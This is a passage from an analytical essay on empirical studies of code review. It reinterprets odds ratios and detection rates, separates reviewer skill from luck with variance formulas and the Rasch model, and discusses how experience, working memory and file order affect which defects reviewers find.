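The checklists had no measurable effect beyond that of the instructions. In the two checklist groups combined, 46 percent found the password in the log and 63 percent found the use of MD5, compared with 46 and 61 percent of those given only instructions. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since the 95 percent confidence interval for each difference extends nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. Hatton also found no significant benefit from a checklist in 308 inspections. His study is stronger evidence that any general effect is small, though his checklist was not about security.

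Participants' comments suggest two reasons for the result. Some ignored the checklist or read it only after they had finished the review. Others read the relevant question but didn't know enough to answer it. Asking whether the hashing method is strong enough doesn't help someone who believes MD5 is fine. A checklist might help more if it named MD5, but naming every unsafe method would make it very long.

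Even so, 32 of the 76 people with a checklist said it had helped. Some said they had read an item, gone back to the code and noticed what they had missed. They may be right about their own reviews, but people without a checklist did just as well, so the checklists may mostly have replaced checks that an alert reviewer would have made anyway.

### What "eight times more likely" means

Braz and colleagues say that developers who received the instructions were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. Taken literally, this is impossible, because 8 of the 33 people without instructions (24 percent) found at least one flaw, and eight times that rate is 194 percent.

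The figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't, so in the group without instructions the odds of finding at least one flaw were 8 to 25. In all, 92 people found at least one flaw, which leaves 84 among the 117 with instructions, and 33 who found nothing. The odds ratio is therefore

$$\frac{84/33}{8/25} \approx 8$$

while the ratio of the two probabilities is

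$$\frac{84/117}{8/33} \approx \frac{72\%}{24\%} \approx 3$$

An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the event is rare in both groups. Here the event was common among people with instructions, so the odds ratio is much larger than the ratio most readers would understand from the word "likely". Braz and colleagues likewise report that developers in the 2021 experiment were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection than the unchecked quantity. The odds ratio is 6.9, but 65 percent of developers found the SQL injection and 21 percent found the unchecked quantity, which is only about a threefold difference.

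The ratio of probabilities can also mislead when one group's probability is close to zero. For the password in the log, the ratio is about 15 because only one person without instructions found the flaw. If two more had found it, the ratio would have fallen to about five. The increase of about 40 percentage points is more useful than any of these ratios to a manager deciding whether to remind reviewers about security.

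### How far the percentages apply to everyday review

The comparisons within these experiments are fairly reliable because the researchers assigned participants at random. The absolute percentages are much weaker evidence about developers in general.

Participants volunteered through web forums, social media and the researchers' own contacts, in return for a five-dollar donation to charity. Roughly seven in ten reported at least three years of professional experience, but nobody verified this. People who volunteer for a code review experiment are probably more interested in reviewing than the average developer, which would make the detection percentages too high.

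Most people who opened the experiments never finished them. In 2022, 522 people opened the first page, 165 completed every step, and Braz and colleagues kept 150 of those. In 2021, 472 people opened the first page and 278 of them left without going further. Those 278 are less of a concern, since they had not yet seen any code and can't have left because they found it hard. The 48 who went past the first page but were not in the final sample of 146 matter more. Overall, 45 percent of the 146 found the vulnerability in the first review. If all 48 would have missed it, the figure would be 34 percent. The same calculation isn't possible for 2022 because the paper doesn't report at which step people left.

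Dropout could also have biased the comparison between the groups in 2022, for instance if weaker reviewers gave up when they saw a long checklist. There is no obvious sign of this, since the groups ended with 33, 41, 35 and 41 people, about as even as random assignment would produce.

In 2021, Braz and colleagues counted a review as valid only if it contained at least one remark, which was a sensible way to remove people who had clicked through without reading. But in ordinary work, some reviewers approve changes with only "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), and a few of these changes contain vulnerabilities. An experiment that excludes such reviews will overstate how often everyday reviewers find flaws.

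None of the participants knew the code, and nothing depended on it. Developers who work on a program every day may know whether another part of it already rejects negative numbers, and they may read more carefully if they will have to deal with the consequences. One participant who missed the MD5 flaw had expected the method to be chosen elsewhere in the software, which a member of a real team could have checked. On the other hand, the changes were short and self-contained, and each flaw was entirely visible on the screen, whereas real changes can be many times longer and spread over several files.

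I suspect these influences make the figures somewhat too high overall, at least for flaws that take more than a few lines to see. The percentages for reviewers who were told to look for security problems need particular caution, because neither experiment reports how many harmless lines those reviewers also flagged. In the Berkeley experiment, reviewers who found more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

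### Flaws that real projects caught and missed

Large open-source projects publish their reviews and, usually after a delay, their vulnerabilities. Researchers can therefore see which flaws reviewers caught and find the reviews in which they missed others. The records cover real reviewers working on their own projects, but researchers can't calculate a detection rate from them.

di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016), in *A security perspective on code review*, studied Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google bases Chrome. They read 1,155 randomly chosen review comments and found that 11 of them, about 1 percent, raised a security issue. This is what one would expect if reviewers seldom think about security unprompted, although it would also be low if few of the changes had security problems.

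Di Biase and colleagues then collected 71 flaws that reviewers had caught and 114 that reviewers had missed. (The paper's abstract swaps the two numbers.) They found the caught flaws by searching the comments from 2014 for words such as "overflow" and "password", and the missed ones by tracing vulnerabilities that entered a public database in 2015. The counts therefore don't show that reviewers caught 38 percent of flaws (71 of 185). A longer list of words or another year of the database would have changed that percentage without any difference in how well people reviewed.

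The caught and missed flaws differed in type. Errors peculiar to C++, such as using memory after the program has released it, made up 11 percent of the caught flaws and 29 percent of the missed ones. Buffer overruns, in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data, made up 8 percent of the caught flaws and 16 percent of the missed ones. Cross-site scripting made up 21 percent of the caught flaws but about 10 percent of the missed ones. di Biase and colleagues suggest that reviewers are more alert to dangers specific to a browser than to those of the programming language.

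In 51 of the 71 cases, one of the two main reviewers raised the security flaw. In just 3 cases, the flaw came to light because a reviewer had called in a security expert.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, collected a larger set of cases from Chromium OS, the related operating system. They searched 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for 105 security-related words and checked the results by hand. They found 516 reviews in which a reviewer had pointed out a flaw, the researchers agreed that the code looked vulnerable, and the code's author had acknowledged the problem or made the recommended change. To find missed flaws, they traced 239 security defects that the project had later fixed to 374 reviews that had approved the faulty code.

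The study uses a case-control design, which medical researchers use to compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. This design can show what distinguishes the two groups but not how common the disease is, because the researchers decide how many of each to include. The counts of 516 caught and 374 missed vulnerabilities therefore don't show that reviewers catch 58 percent of all vulnerabilities.

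Reviewers did better with flaws they could recognise from a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function or a miscalculated buffer size. They more often missed flaws that require running the code or understanding more of the program. These include mistakes in managing how long a resource stays in use, checking who a user is, and validating input. Reviewers in the 2021 experiment also did poorly at finding the unchecked quantity, an input validation flaw, even though it was visible within a few lines.

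The two studies only partly agree about memory errors. Di Biase and colleagues were surprised that Chromium's reviewers missed so many, because they considered these errors highly localised and quick to check. The results of Paul and colleagues suggest that some are less localised than they seem, since a reviewer often has to follow a piece of memory through several functions to know whether the program has already released it. This doesn't explain why buffer overruns were relatively common among the missed flaws in one project, while mistakes in buffer sizes were relatively likely to be caught in the other. These two findings may not conflict, because the projects and the classifications differ.

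Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model to distinguish reviews that caught a security flaw from reviews that missed one. Given one review of each kind, it correctly picks the one that caught the flaw 91 percent of the time. Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change touched more directories and also, surprisingly, when they had done more reviews in the past. I doubt that practice makes reviewers worse. Experienced reviewers probably receive the harder changes, and may have more of them waiting, so the result may reflect the work they get more than their ability.

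Memory errors are also a problem in the C and C++ code of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, and of the programming language PHP. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) searched 135,560 review comments from the two projects for coding weaknesses, which are faults that could lead to a vulnerability, whether or not anyone has shown how to exploit them. Errors in handling memory and other resources made up only 4 to 9 percent of the concerns that reviewers raised, but 17 to 29 percent of the projects' known vulnerabilities. Reviewers may be overlooking these errors, or the errors may be more likely than others to lead to something an attacker can use.

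Charoenwet and colleagues tracked what happened after the concerns were raised. Developers tried to fix the problem in about 40 percent of cases. In roughly a third, they acknowledged it without changing the code in that review, sometimes because they planned a separate fix or couldn't agree on the right one. In 6 to 9 percent, they merged the change without resolving the discussion. In an experiment, every sound concern would count as a find, but users are safer only if someone fixes the code.

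## How much of the spread is lasting skill

Reviewers of exactly equal ability will usually get different scores, because noticing a particular defect is partly a matter of luck. In the Berkeley experiment, 30 people looked for seven vulnerabilities. Suppose that all 30 had been equally able, with a one-in-three chance of finding each vulnerability. Their scores would have varied as if each person had rolled a die seven times and counted the fives and sixes:

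| Vulnerabilities found | Chance for one person | Expected number of people out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 20.5% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 30.7% | 9.2 |
| 3 | 25.6% | 7.7 |
| 4 | 12.8% | 3.8 |
| 5 or more | 4.5% | 1.4 |

About two people would find nothing, and one or two would find five or more. A second test would put different people at the top, but a manager who saw these results would probably conclude that the team had a couple of excellent reviewers and a couple of people who shouldn't review code. Nobody in the real experiment found all seven, but that is weak evidence about how much the reviewers differed, because there is only about a 1 percent chance that anyone in this example would.

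### Separating skill from luck

If every reviewer looks for the same number of defects, a formula splits the variance of their scores (the square of the standard deviation) into a part due to luck and a part due to real differences:

$$\text{observed variance} = \frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)s^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of defects, $m$ is the average detection rate, and $s^2$ is the variance of the reviewers' true rates. A reviewer's true rate is the share they would find over a very long series of similar defects.

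The first term is the variance that equally able reviewers would produce by chance. In the example it is $\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{2}{3}\div 7$, or 0.032, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. It shrinks as the number of defects grows, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

The second term is the contribution of real differences between reviewers. It is slightly smaller than $s^2$ because the first term overstates luck when reviewers differ. Luck doesn't affect the results of a reviewer who always finds every defect or never finds any, and it affects reviewers near either extreme less than those in the middle.

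With only one defect, the second term disappears, which is why an experiment with a single flaw can't show how much reviewers differ.

With more defects, we can estimate $s$ by rearranging the formula. If the 30 reviewers found one third of the defects on average and their scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the observed variance would be 0.0625. Subtracting 0.032 for luck and dividing by six sevenths gives about 0.036, so the true rates would have a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points.

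The table below shows how much the number of defects in a test matters when the average detection rate is one third. The last column gives the correlation to expect if the same reviewers took two equally hard tests, assuming their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

| Defects in the test | Standard deviation from luck alone | Correlation between two tests |
|---|---|---|
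| 7 | 18 points | 0.44 |
| 20 | 11 points | 0.69 |
| 50 | 7 points | 0.85 |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.92 |

A test with seven defects is therefore a poor way to rank individuals, even when they really do differ a good deal.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer's finds are independent once his true rate is fixed. But someone who slept badly or had to take three phone calls may miss several defects in the same sitting. The formula treats this as a real difference between reviewers, even though it may disappear the next day. An estimate of $s$ from a single session is therefore closer to an upper limit on differences in lasting skill than a measurement of them.

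### Allowing for easy and hard defects

The formula assumes that every defect is equally hard to find. If some are easier than others and everyone reviews the same code, luck matters less than the formula implies. In the extreme case, every reviewer might find the same four of seven vulnerabilities and miss the other three. They would all score 57 percent and luck would play no part, but the formula's first term would still predict a standard deviation of 19 points.

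The correction is to subtract the variance in difficulty from the luck term:

$$\text{observed variance} = \frac{m(1-m)-v}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)s^2$$

where $v$ is the variance, from one defect to another, of a typical reviewer's chance of finding it. Leaving $v$ out makes luck look too important and skill not important enough.

The opposite error can occur when reviewers work on different code, because the formula then mistakes an easy module for an able reviewer.

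A more flexible approach gives each reviewer an ability and each defect a difficulty. Educational testers, who have the same problem with pupils and exam questions, call this the Rasch model. The log-odds that reviewer $i$ finds defect $j$ equal the difference between the two:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j$$

When a reviewer's ability equals a defect's difficulty, the reviewer has an even chance of finding it. Each additional point of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Two reviewers with abilities of 1 and −1 have chances of 73 and 27 percent on a defect of difficulty 0, a gap of 46 points. On a defect of difficulty 2, their chances are 27 and 5 percent, a gap of only 22 points. The same two people can therefore look very different in one experiment and fairly similar in another because the second used harder defects.

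Fitting this model requires a record of which reviewer found which defect, rather than individual totals or group averages. The reviewers needn't all read the same code, but enough of them must read code containing the same defects to link their results. If one group reads only module X and another only module Y, nobody can tell whether the first group did better because its members were more able or because its module was easier. In *Mastering Variation in Human Studies*, Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues likewise recommend analysing individual tasks and participants as well as totals, since totals can make a person's performance on a task look better or worse than it was.

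The model also requires many defects per reviewer. With seven defects and a one-in-three chance of finding each, the 95 percent confidence interval for a reviewer's odds of finding a defect runs from about a fifth of the estimate to about five times the estimate. With 50 such defects, it runs from a little over half the estimate to just under double.

A further assumption is that one number can describe a reviewer's ability. If some reviewers are good at finding memory errors and others at finding SQL injection, different defects will be hard for different reviewers, and no single ranking of reviewers or defects will fit. One way to check is to test whether reviewers who find one kind of defect are also more likely to find another.

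### Do the same people find different defects?

The 2022 security experiment allows such a check because every participant reviewed code with two vulnerabilities, a password written to an error log and the use of MD5, an outdated hashing method. Braz and colleagues don't report how many people found both, but their counts are enough to work it out. The calculations below use those counts and are not results from the paper.

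Of the 150 participants, 55 found the password in the log, 80 found the use of MD5, and 92 found at least one of the two. Adding 55 and 80 counts anyone who found both twice, so the number who found both is

$$55 + 80 - 92 = 43$$

Among the 33 people who received no security instructions, eight made one find each and nobody made two. All 43 were therefore among the 117 people whom the researchers had told to look for security problems. In that group, 54 found the password and 73 found MD5, which gives this table:

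| | Found MD5 | Missed MD5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the password | 43 | 11 | 54 |
| Missed the password | 30 | 33 | 63 |
| Total | 73 | 44 | 117 |

If the two finds had been unrelated, the expected number of people with both would have been

$$\frac{54 \times 73}{117} \approx 34$$

The actual number was nine higher. Of those who found the password, 80 percent also found MD5, compared with 48 percent of those who missed it. The correlation between the two finds is

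$$\frac{43\times 33 - 11\times 30}{\sqrt{54\times 63\times 73\times 44}} \approx 0.33$$

with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.48. This is a stronger relationship than it may appear. More people found MD5 than the password, so even if everyone who found the password had also found MD5, the correlation would have been only 0.72.

The three instructed groups had similar success rates, so combining people with and without a checklist doesn't explain the result. Calculating the expected number separately for each group and adding them also gives 34. Including the 33 people without instructions would have created a correlation even among equally able reviewers, because the instructions raised the chance of both finds.

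#### What the correlation implies about the spread

Among the 117 reviewers, 33 scored 0 percent, 41 scored 50 percent and 43 scored 100 percent. These scores have a variance of 0.161, or a standard deviation of 40 points. The simple version of the formula gives a standard deviation of 27 points for the true rates. This rises to 28 points after allowing for the password being harder to find than MD5, assuming that this made the same difference to everyone. The uncertainty range is wide, roughly 19 to 34 points.

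On this estimate, about half of the observed variance came from luck and the other half from differences between the reviewers. If the true rates roughly follow a bell curve, about one reviewer in six had less than a 26 percent chance of finding a typical flaw of this kind, and another one in six had more than an 82 percent chance. This is a big difference for a team that relies on one reviewer per change.

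Lasting skill is unlikely to explain all of the spread. Reviewers looked at both flaws in the same sitting, and Braz and colleagues found that people were more likely to notice the password flaw if they spent longer on the review, and less likely if they were interrupted for longer. A bored volunteer who skimmed the code would tend to miss both flaws, but might have found them on a better day. The flaws are also fairly similar, since both expose sensitive data, so someone who had recently worked on password storage would have had an advantage with both.

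The correlation could also have been biased downward if some people stopped looking after finding one flaw. Braz and colleagues considered this possibility, but only to check their result about the instructions. They repeated the analysis as if everyone who had found one flaw had found both, and the instructions still made a significant difference.

#### The 2021 experiment

In the earlier experiment, each change contained one vulnerability and one ordinary bug. Braz and colleagues tested whether people who found the bug were more or less likely to find the vulnerability. They found no statistically significant association among all 146 participants, among those whose code contained the SQL injection, or among those whose code contained the unchecked quantity.

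This could mean that finding ordinary bugs and finding vulnerabilities are different skills, but the experiment was too small to show that they are unrelated. In the paper's main statistical model, finding the bug multiplied the odds of finding the vulnerability by 1.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 4.2. For the two flaws in 2022, the figure is 4.3, with an interval of 1.9 to 9.8. The 2021 model also controlled for how often participants reviewed code and whether they thought about security while programming. If these habits help people find both bugs and vulnerabilities, controlling for them removed part of the link.

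The two results are therefore compatible. The link between finding an ordinary bug and finding a vulnerability may well be weaker than the link between finding one vulnerability and finding another, especially among reviewers who haven't been told to think about security. Neither experiment was designed to compare the two links.

#### A check that could not find differences

A test in the 2022 paper seems to contradict the calculation above. Braz and colleagues fitted a multilevel model, with a separate term for variation between reviewers, and found "little to none". They took this as a sign that a simpler model was appropriate.

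However, they analysed the two vulnerabilities in separate models, so each model had only one outcome per reviewer, found or missed. If the multilevel check used the data in the same way, it couldn't have detected differences between reviewers, however large, and a result of "little to none" would be expected. This is the $n=1$ case of the formula, where $s^2$ drops out.

The simpler model was still a reasonable way to measure the effect of the instructions, which was the paper's purpose. To measure how much reviewers differ, the researchers could have put both vulnerabilities into one model, with two outcomes per person. More people found both than expected by chance, which suggests that this model would have shown differences between reviewers, though some of these might have disappeared after adjusting for time spent and how often people were interrupted.

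### The programmer who was 28 times faster

Many people's ideas about differences between programmers come from a much older experiment. Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968) reported in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* that one experienced programmer took 170 hours to debug a program and another took 6. This ratio of 28 to 1 became famous, but it compares debugging times and doesn't measure how many defects reviewers find.

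The experiment was designed to compare two ways of using a computer. Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years of experience, each wrote and debugged two programs, one that evaluated algebraic equations and one that found the path through a maze. They debugged one program online, at a terminal that responded immediately, and the other offline, waiting two hours for the results of each run. The figure of 28 to 1 comes from the algebra program. Each programmer debugged his own code, so the slowest may have taken longer partly because he had written more bugs.

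Lampson (1967) criticised an earlier report of the experiment for failing to consider what its numbers meant. Dickey, in *Programmer Variability* (1981), re-examined the original data and found that the programmer who took 170 hours had worked offline in machine language, while the one who took 6 had worked online in a high-level language. Dickey concluded that, after allowing for such differences and for how well people knew the online system, only a 5 to 1 ratio could be attributed to the programmers themselves.

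Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, arrives at a somewhat larger ratio than Dickey. Comparing only people who had worked under the same conditions reduces the ratio from 28 to 14, and leaving out the three who used machine language reduces it to 9.5. The difference between Dickey's figure and Prechelt's suggests how sensitive these ratios are to who is included, since with so few people, excluding one slow programmer can halve the result.

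Prechelt also objects that such ratios grow with the size of the group. In defect counts, luck alone can produce this growth. Suppose that equally able reviewers each have a 50% chance of finding each of 20 defects. The best of ten reviewers will typically find about twice as many as the worst, and the best of a hundred about three and a half times as many.

Prechelt suggests splitting each group into a slower and a faster half and comparing the typical member of each, so that one extreme person affects the result much less. This gives a ratio of 3.3 for the algebra program. He also collected 1,491 measurements of working time from 614 people in other software experiments. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, and the slowest quarter took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. Most of these people were probably computer science students, and Prechelt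 warns that working programmers may differ more because their backgrounds are more mixed.

Reviewers differed relatively little in the time they took. Prechelt suggests this is because a reviewer can declare the job finished at almost any moment, so differences in ability mostly affect the quality of the review. Some experiments also recommended a reading speed, which may have made review times more similar. Differences in review time are therefore a poor guide to how much reviewers' detection rates differ.

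### Testing the same people again

The most direct way to measure lasting skill is to test the same reviewers on different code on several days. Luck or a bad night's sleep on one day doesn't affect a reviewer's score a month later. If the tests are well matched, the covariance between reviewers' scores on the two days therefore estimates the lasting part of $s^2$, without the luck formula.

Courses in the Personal Software Process teach programmers to record and improve their own performance. They have produced a large set of repeated measurements, though of effort rather than defects found. Nichols (2020), in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, analysed data from 494 people who had taken such a course and written the same ten small programs in C. Most were professionals, but half had less than a year of experience. For each program, Nichols compared each person's time with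 the group's average.

On a single program, the slowest person could take 55 times as long as the fastest, but the same people were rarely the slowest or the fastest each time. Only about half of the variance in effort came from differences between programmers, and the other half from the same programmer doing relatively well on one program and badly on another. Across the ten programs, a typical person's rank varied by 249 places out of 494. Of the 494 programmers, 482 beat the average time at least once.

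Some of this variation within individuals may reflect learning, since people who improved faster than their classmates would have risen in the rankings during the course. Some may reflect how well each program suited each person. Neither is quite luck, but a manager who judged people by a single program would have been misled just as badly.

If half of the variance in results on one program comes from lasting differences between people, their results on two programs should correlate at about 0.5. Averaging over $k$ programs raises the lasting share to $k/(k+1)$, which is 91 percent for ten. Still, Nichols considered ten programs barely sufficient to rank people. Those ranked in the top 5 percent overall could be placed with confidence only in the top 20 percent, and most of the others were indistinguishable from about half of their classmates.

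It isn't clear how well this carries over to code review. Writing a program that passes tests is a different task from noticing a flaw in somebody else's code, and a slow programmer might be a careful reviewer. Participants in the course also reviewed their own code and recorded their defects. Records like these might show how consistently people find their own mistakes, but Nichols's analysis covers only effort.

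The Lucent project is more relevant because it followed the same professional reviewers for eighteen months. Two of them stood out in the statistical model of its inspections, which one good day couldn't explain, so at least some of the difference between reviewers probably lasts. It is unclear how much lasts, because the project produced counts of defects rather than detection rates.

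## What the better reviewers do and know

A reviewer looks over the code, works out what it does, follows data from one part to another, decides whether anything odd is really wrong, and then reports it or doesn't. A reviewer can miss a defect at any of these steps, so two reviewers with the same detection rate may have different weaknesses. Researchers have observed some of the steps directly, but for others they have only correlations between detection and a trait such as memory or experience, which don't show that the trait is the cause.

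### The first look at the code

In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues used a camera to record which line of code a reviewer was looking at. Five graduate students each reviewed six C programs of 12 to 23 lines, knowing that each program had one defect. One program was supposed to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n but stopped one number short. A review ended when the student found the defect or after five minutes.

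The students usually read the whole program briefly from top to bottom and then returned to a few places. They looked at 73 percent of the lines in the first 30 percent of the time. Uwano and colleagues called this first reading the "scan" and measured how long each student took to get through 80 percent of the lines. Students who scanned quickly tended to take longer to find the defect.

Longer first scans went with shorter total times, probably because reviewers learn from a careful first reading what the program is for and which parts to suspect. This is more striking than it looks because the total includes the scan, so a longer scan would normally make it longer. But all 27 usable recordings came from the same five students, and one or two slow students who happened to skim could have produced the pattern. Nobody told the students how long to scan, so we can't tell from the experiment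 whether scanning for longer would help.

Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012) repeated the experiment and also found that people who scanned for longer detected the defect faster, according to a summary in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. Both experiments measured how fast people found a defect they knew was there. In a real review, where there may be nothing to find, someone who skims might approve the change and miss defects, rather than just take longer to find them. Neither experiment measured how many defects reviewers would miss this way.

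### Connecting distant parts of the code

Reviewers can spot some defects by looking at a single line. Other defects are "delocalised", which means they are impossible or much harder to find without combining knowledge of several parts of the code.

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, tested whether people with better working memory find more delocalised defects. Working memory briefly holds information while a person is using it, as when a reader remembers who "she" refers to. The 50 participants, 46 of them professionals, each reviewed one small change and two large ones to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The three changes contained 22 known defects. Most were deliberately inserted, and six were delocalised.

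One of the six was in a change that let users rearrange the columns of a file list. A function in one file expected a column's old position followed by its new position, but code in another file passed the new position first. Each piece looked fine alone, so the reviewer had to remember the order in one while reading the other.

After the reviews, 45 participants took a memory test in which they solved simple sums while trying to remember letters that appeared between them. Baum and colleagues then checked whether the number of defects people found was related to their memory scores and other characteristics. They used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of reviewers. For memory, tau is 1 if the person with the better score always found more defects, −1 if that person always found fewer, and 0 if that person found more as often as fewer.

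| | Tau, all defects | Tau, delocalised defects |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Professional development experience | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| How often the person reviews code | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Working memory | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Working memory was modestly correlated with finding delocalised defects and barely correlated with finding defects in general. The tau of 0.24 for delocalised defects means that, leaving ties aside, the reviewer with the better memory found more of them in roughly 62 percent of pairs. Reviewers who found many of these defects generally had high memory scores, but plenty of reviewers with high scores found few.

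The true relationship may be somewhat stronger. With only six delocalised defects to find, luck had a large influence on each person's count. Memory scores were also bunched near the top, with a median of 45 out of 50, which made good memories hard to distinguish from very good ones. But this is a single experiment, which Baum and colleagues describe as the first on the subject. They suggest sending changes that are prone to delocalised defects to reviewers with better working memory. A tau of 0.24 seems a weak basis for deciding who reviews what, especially as it would mean giving employees a test related to general intelligence.

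#### Time and the size of the change

Time spent was the strongest predictor in the table but, as at Lucent, people may have taken longer because they found more.

Comparing the same people on different reviews partly avoids the problem. Everyone in the experiment reviewed two large changes, and about half of them started with each. On average, they spent 30 minutes on the first and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0. Tiredness may have contributed to both declines, but their memory capacity and years of experience hadn't changed. Differences in effort therefore probably explain part of the spread between reviewers, and effort is easier to change than memory capacity.

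The size of the change mattered even more. In the small change, reviewers saw 31 lines, and 76 percent of them noticed the swapped column positions. In one of the large changes, they saw 490 lines containing two defects of the same type; 38 percent noticed one and 32 percent noticed the other. These were different swaps, and some may have been harder to spot, but that seems unlikely to fully explain a gap of about 40 percentage points.

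Baum and colleagues expected large changes to hurt the performance of reviewers with weaker memories the most, but found no significant sign of this. Large changes may overload everyone's memory, or reviewers may give each line less attention when there are hundreds.

### Judging a suspicion and reporting it

A reviewer who notices something odd still has to decide whether it is a defect. *The Significance of Participant Experience when Evaluating Software Inspection Techniques* (McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues, 2009) compared how 26 professionals and 36 university students made this decision. Each participant inspected about 200 lines of Java containing 14 seeded defects, eight of them delocalised. The averages below combine three groups that used different reading techniques.

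| | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 14 | 5.0 (36%) | 2.9 (20%) |
| Delocalised defects found, of 8 | 2.6 (33%) | 1.6 (20%) |
| False alarms | 0.5 | 1.3 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The professionals raised fewer false alarms than the students, and about 91 percent of their reports were of real defects, compared with 69 percent of the students' reports. Greater willingness to report problems would have led to more false alarms, so the professionals were evidently better at telling defects from harmless code.

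In the Berkeley security experiment, by contrast, reviewers who found more defects also raised more false alarms. Both results can be right, because the reviewers hired for that experiment may have differed mainly in how cautious they were, while professionals and students also differ in what they know. Baum and colleagues reduced the influence of caution by asking participants to report anything they suspected.

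The professionals found more of both the delocalised defects (33 percent, against the students' 20 percent) and the other six defects (40 percent against 21 percent). So experience doesn't seem to help mainly by making it easier to connect distant parts of a program.

Comments after the inspection suggest that professionals and students also had different priorities. The professionals seemed to care more about whether the program did what its users needed than about how it was structured, and to decide for themselves which parts mattered. More than 60 percent of them remarked that the code had no documentation, compared with 17 percent of the students. McMeekin and colleagues didn't test whether people with these priorities found more defects, so the priorities are only a plausible explanation of why the professionals did better.

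### Experience, practice and familiarity with the code

Professionals don't always find more defects than students, as Porter and Votta's experiment with requirements documents showed. Knowledge that fits the material, such as those students' training in formal methods, may matter more than working in the industry. Comparing professionals with students doesn't show whether a professional with fifteen years of experience finds more defects than one with three.

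In the memory experiment, whose participants were mostly professionals, those with more years of development experience tended to find more defects (tau = 0.24). Baum and colleagues examined about ten background factors, and experience was one of the strongest. When that many factors are compared, chance usually inflates the strongest correlations.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, 72 of them software developers, to review a Java change with two seeded defects. Neither years of professional software development nor experience with Java or code review significantly predicted who found either defect.

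That result does not rule out a moderate effect. For one of the two defects, each step up the scale of development experience multiplied the odds of finding it by 0.98, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.5. The statistical model also included all three kinds of experience. People who have programmed for a long time have usually reviewed for a long time too, so the model divided any benefit between overlapping measures.

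The evidence on practice is just as mixed. In the memory experiment, people who often reviewed code did somewhat better. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, people who had reviewed more often in the previous three months were significantly less likely to find one of the two defects. The second result may well be due to chance. The researchers checked seven background measures against each defect, and with fourteen checks there is about an even chance that at least one will look significant even if none of the measures matters.

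The table below combines these results with those from earlier experiments.

| Measure | Went with finding more | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Being a professional rather than a student | McMeekin and colleagues (36% against 20%) | Porter and Votta, on requirements documents (27% against 41%) |
| Years of experience | Baum and colleagues (tau 0.24) | Fregnan and colleagues; the Berkeley experiment |
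| Amount of reviewing | Baum and colleagues (tau 0.20) | Fregnan and colleagues; Paul and colleagues, where reviewers with more past reviews missed more |
| Education | | The Berkeley experiment |
| Time spent on the review | Baum and colleagues (tau 0.35); Porter and colleagues (correlation 0.26); Braz and colleagues, for the password in the log | Fregnan and colleagues |
| Working memory | Baum and colleagues, for delocalised defects (tau 0.24) | Baum and colleagues, for other defects |

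Experience probably helps a little on average. But an employer who chose between two professionals only by how long each had worked would pick the better reviewer about 62 percent of the time on the most favourable of these results, and barely more than half the time on the others.

Familiarity with the particular program could matter more than years in the profession. The controlled experiments provide little evidence on this because the researchers deliberately chose code that participants didn't know, to avoid giving anyone an unfair advantage. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) lists a mismatch between the code and the reviewer's expertise among the causes of slower and less effective reviews. It also describes an eye-tracking and medical imaging experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which developers assessing unfamiliar code often relied on patterns they already knew or on recent experience.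 This shortcut is reasonable, but it can mislead reviewers when the program doesn't follow those patterns.

At Lucent, the compiler's developers commented heavily on maintenance, so familiarity with the code may change what people comment on more than it raises their detection rate. Researchers could test this by seeding defects in a change to a real project and giving it to people who work on the project and to equally experienced people who don't.

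### The same reviewer in a different position

Fregnan and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to test whether a file's position in the list affects what reviewers find in it. Popular review tools list files alphabetically, and people tend to follow that order. Bacchelli (2022) cites a study in which reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews and moved to the next file in order almost 40 percent of the time.

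The change had five files of similar length, with one defect in the first file and one in the last. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions, which swapped the positions of the two faulty files.

One defect was a boundary error. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 were supposed to get a 10 percent discount, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. The other was a missing "break", the instruction that tells a Java program to stop after handling one case in a list. Without it, the program calculated the shipping cost for the United Kingdom and then ran the next case, which doubled the cost.

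| | Found when its file was first | Found when its file was last |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the boundary case is statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't show that position affects some defects and not others. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 6 to 43 percentage points for the boundary case and −10 to 28 for the missing "break". These intervals overlap a great deal, so position could have the same effect on both defects.

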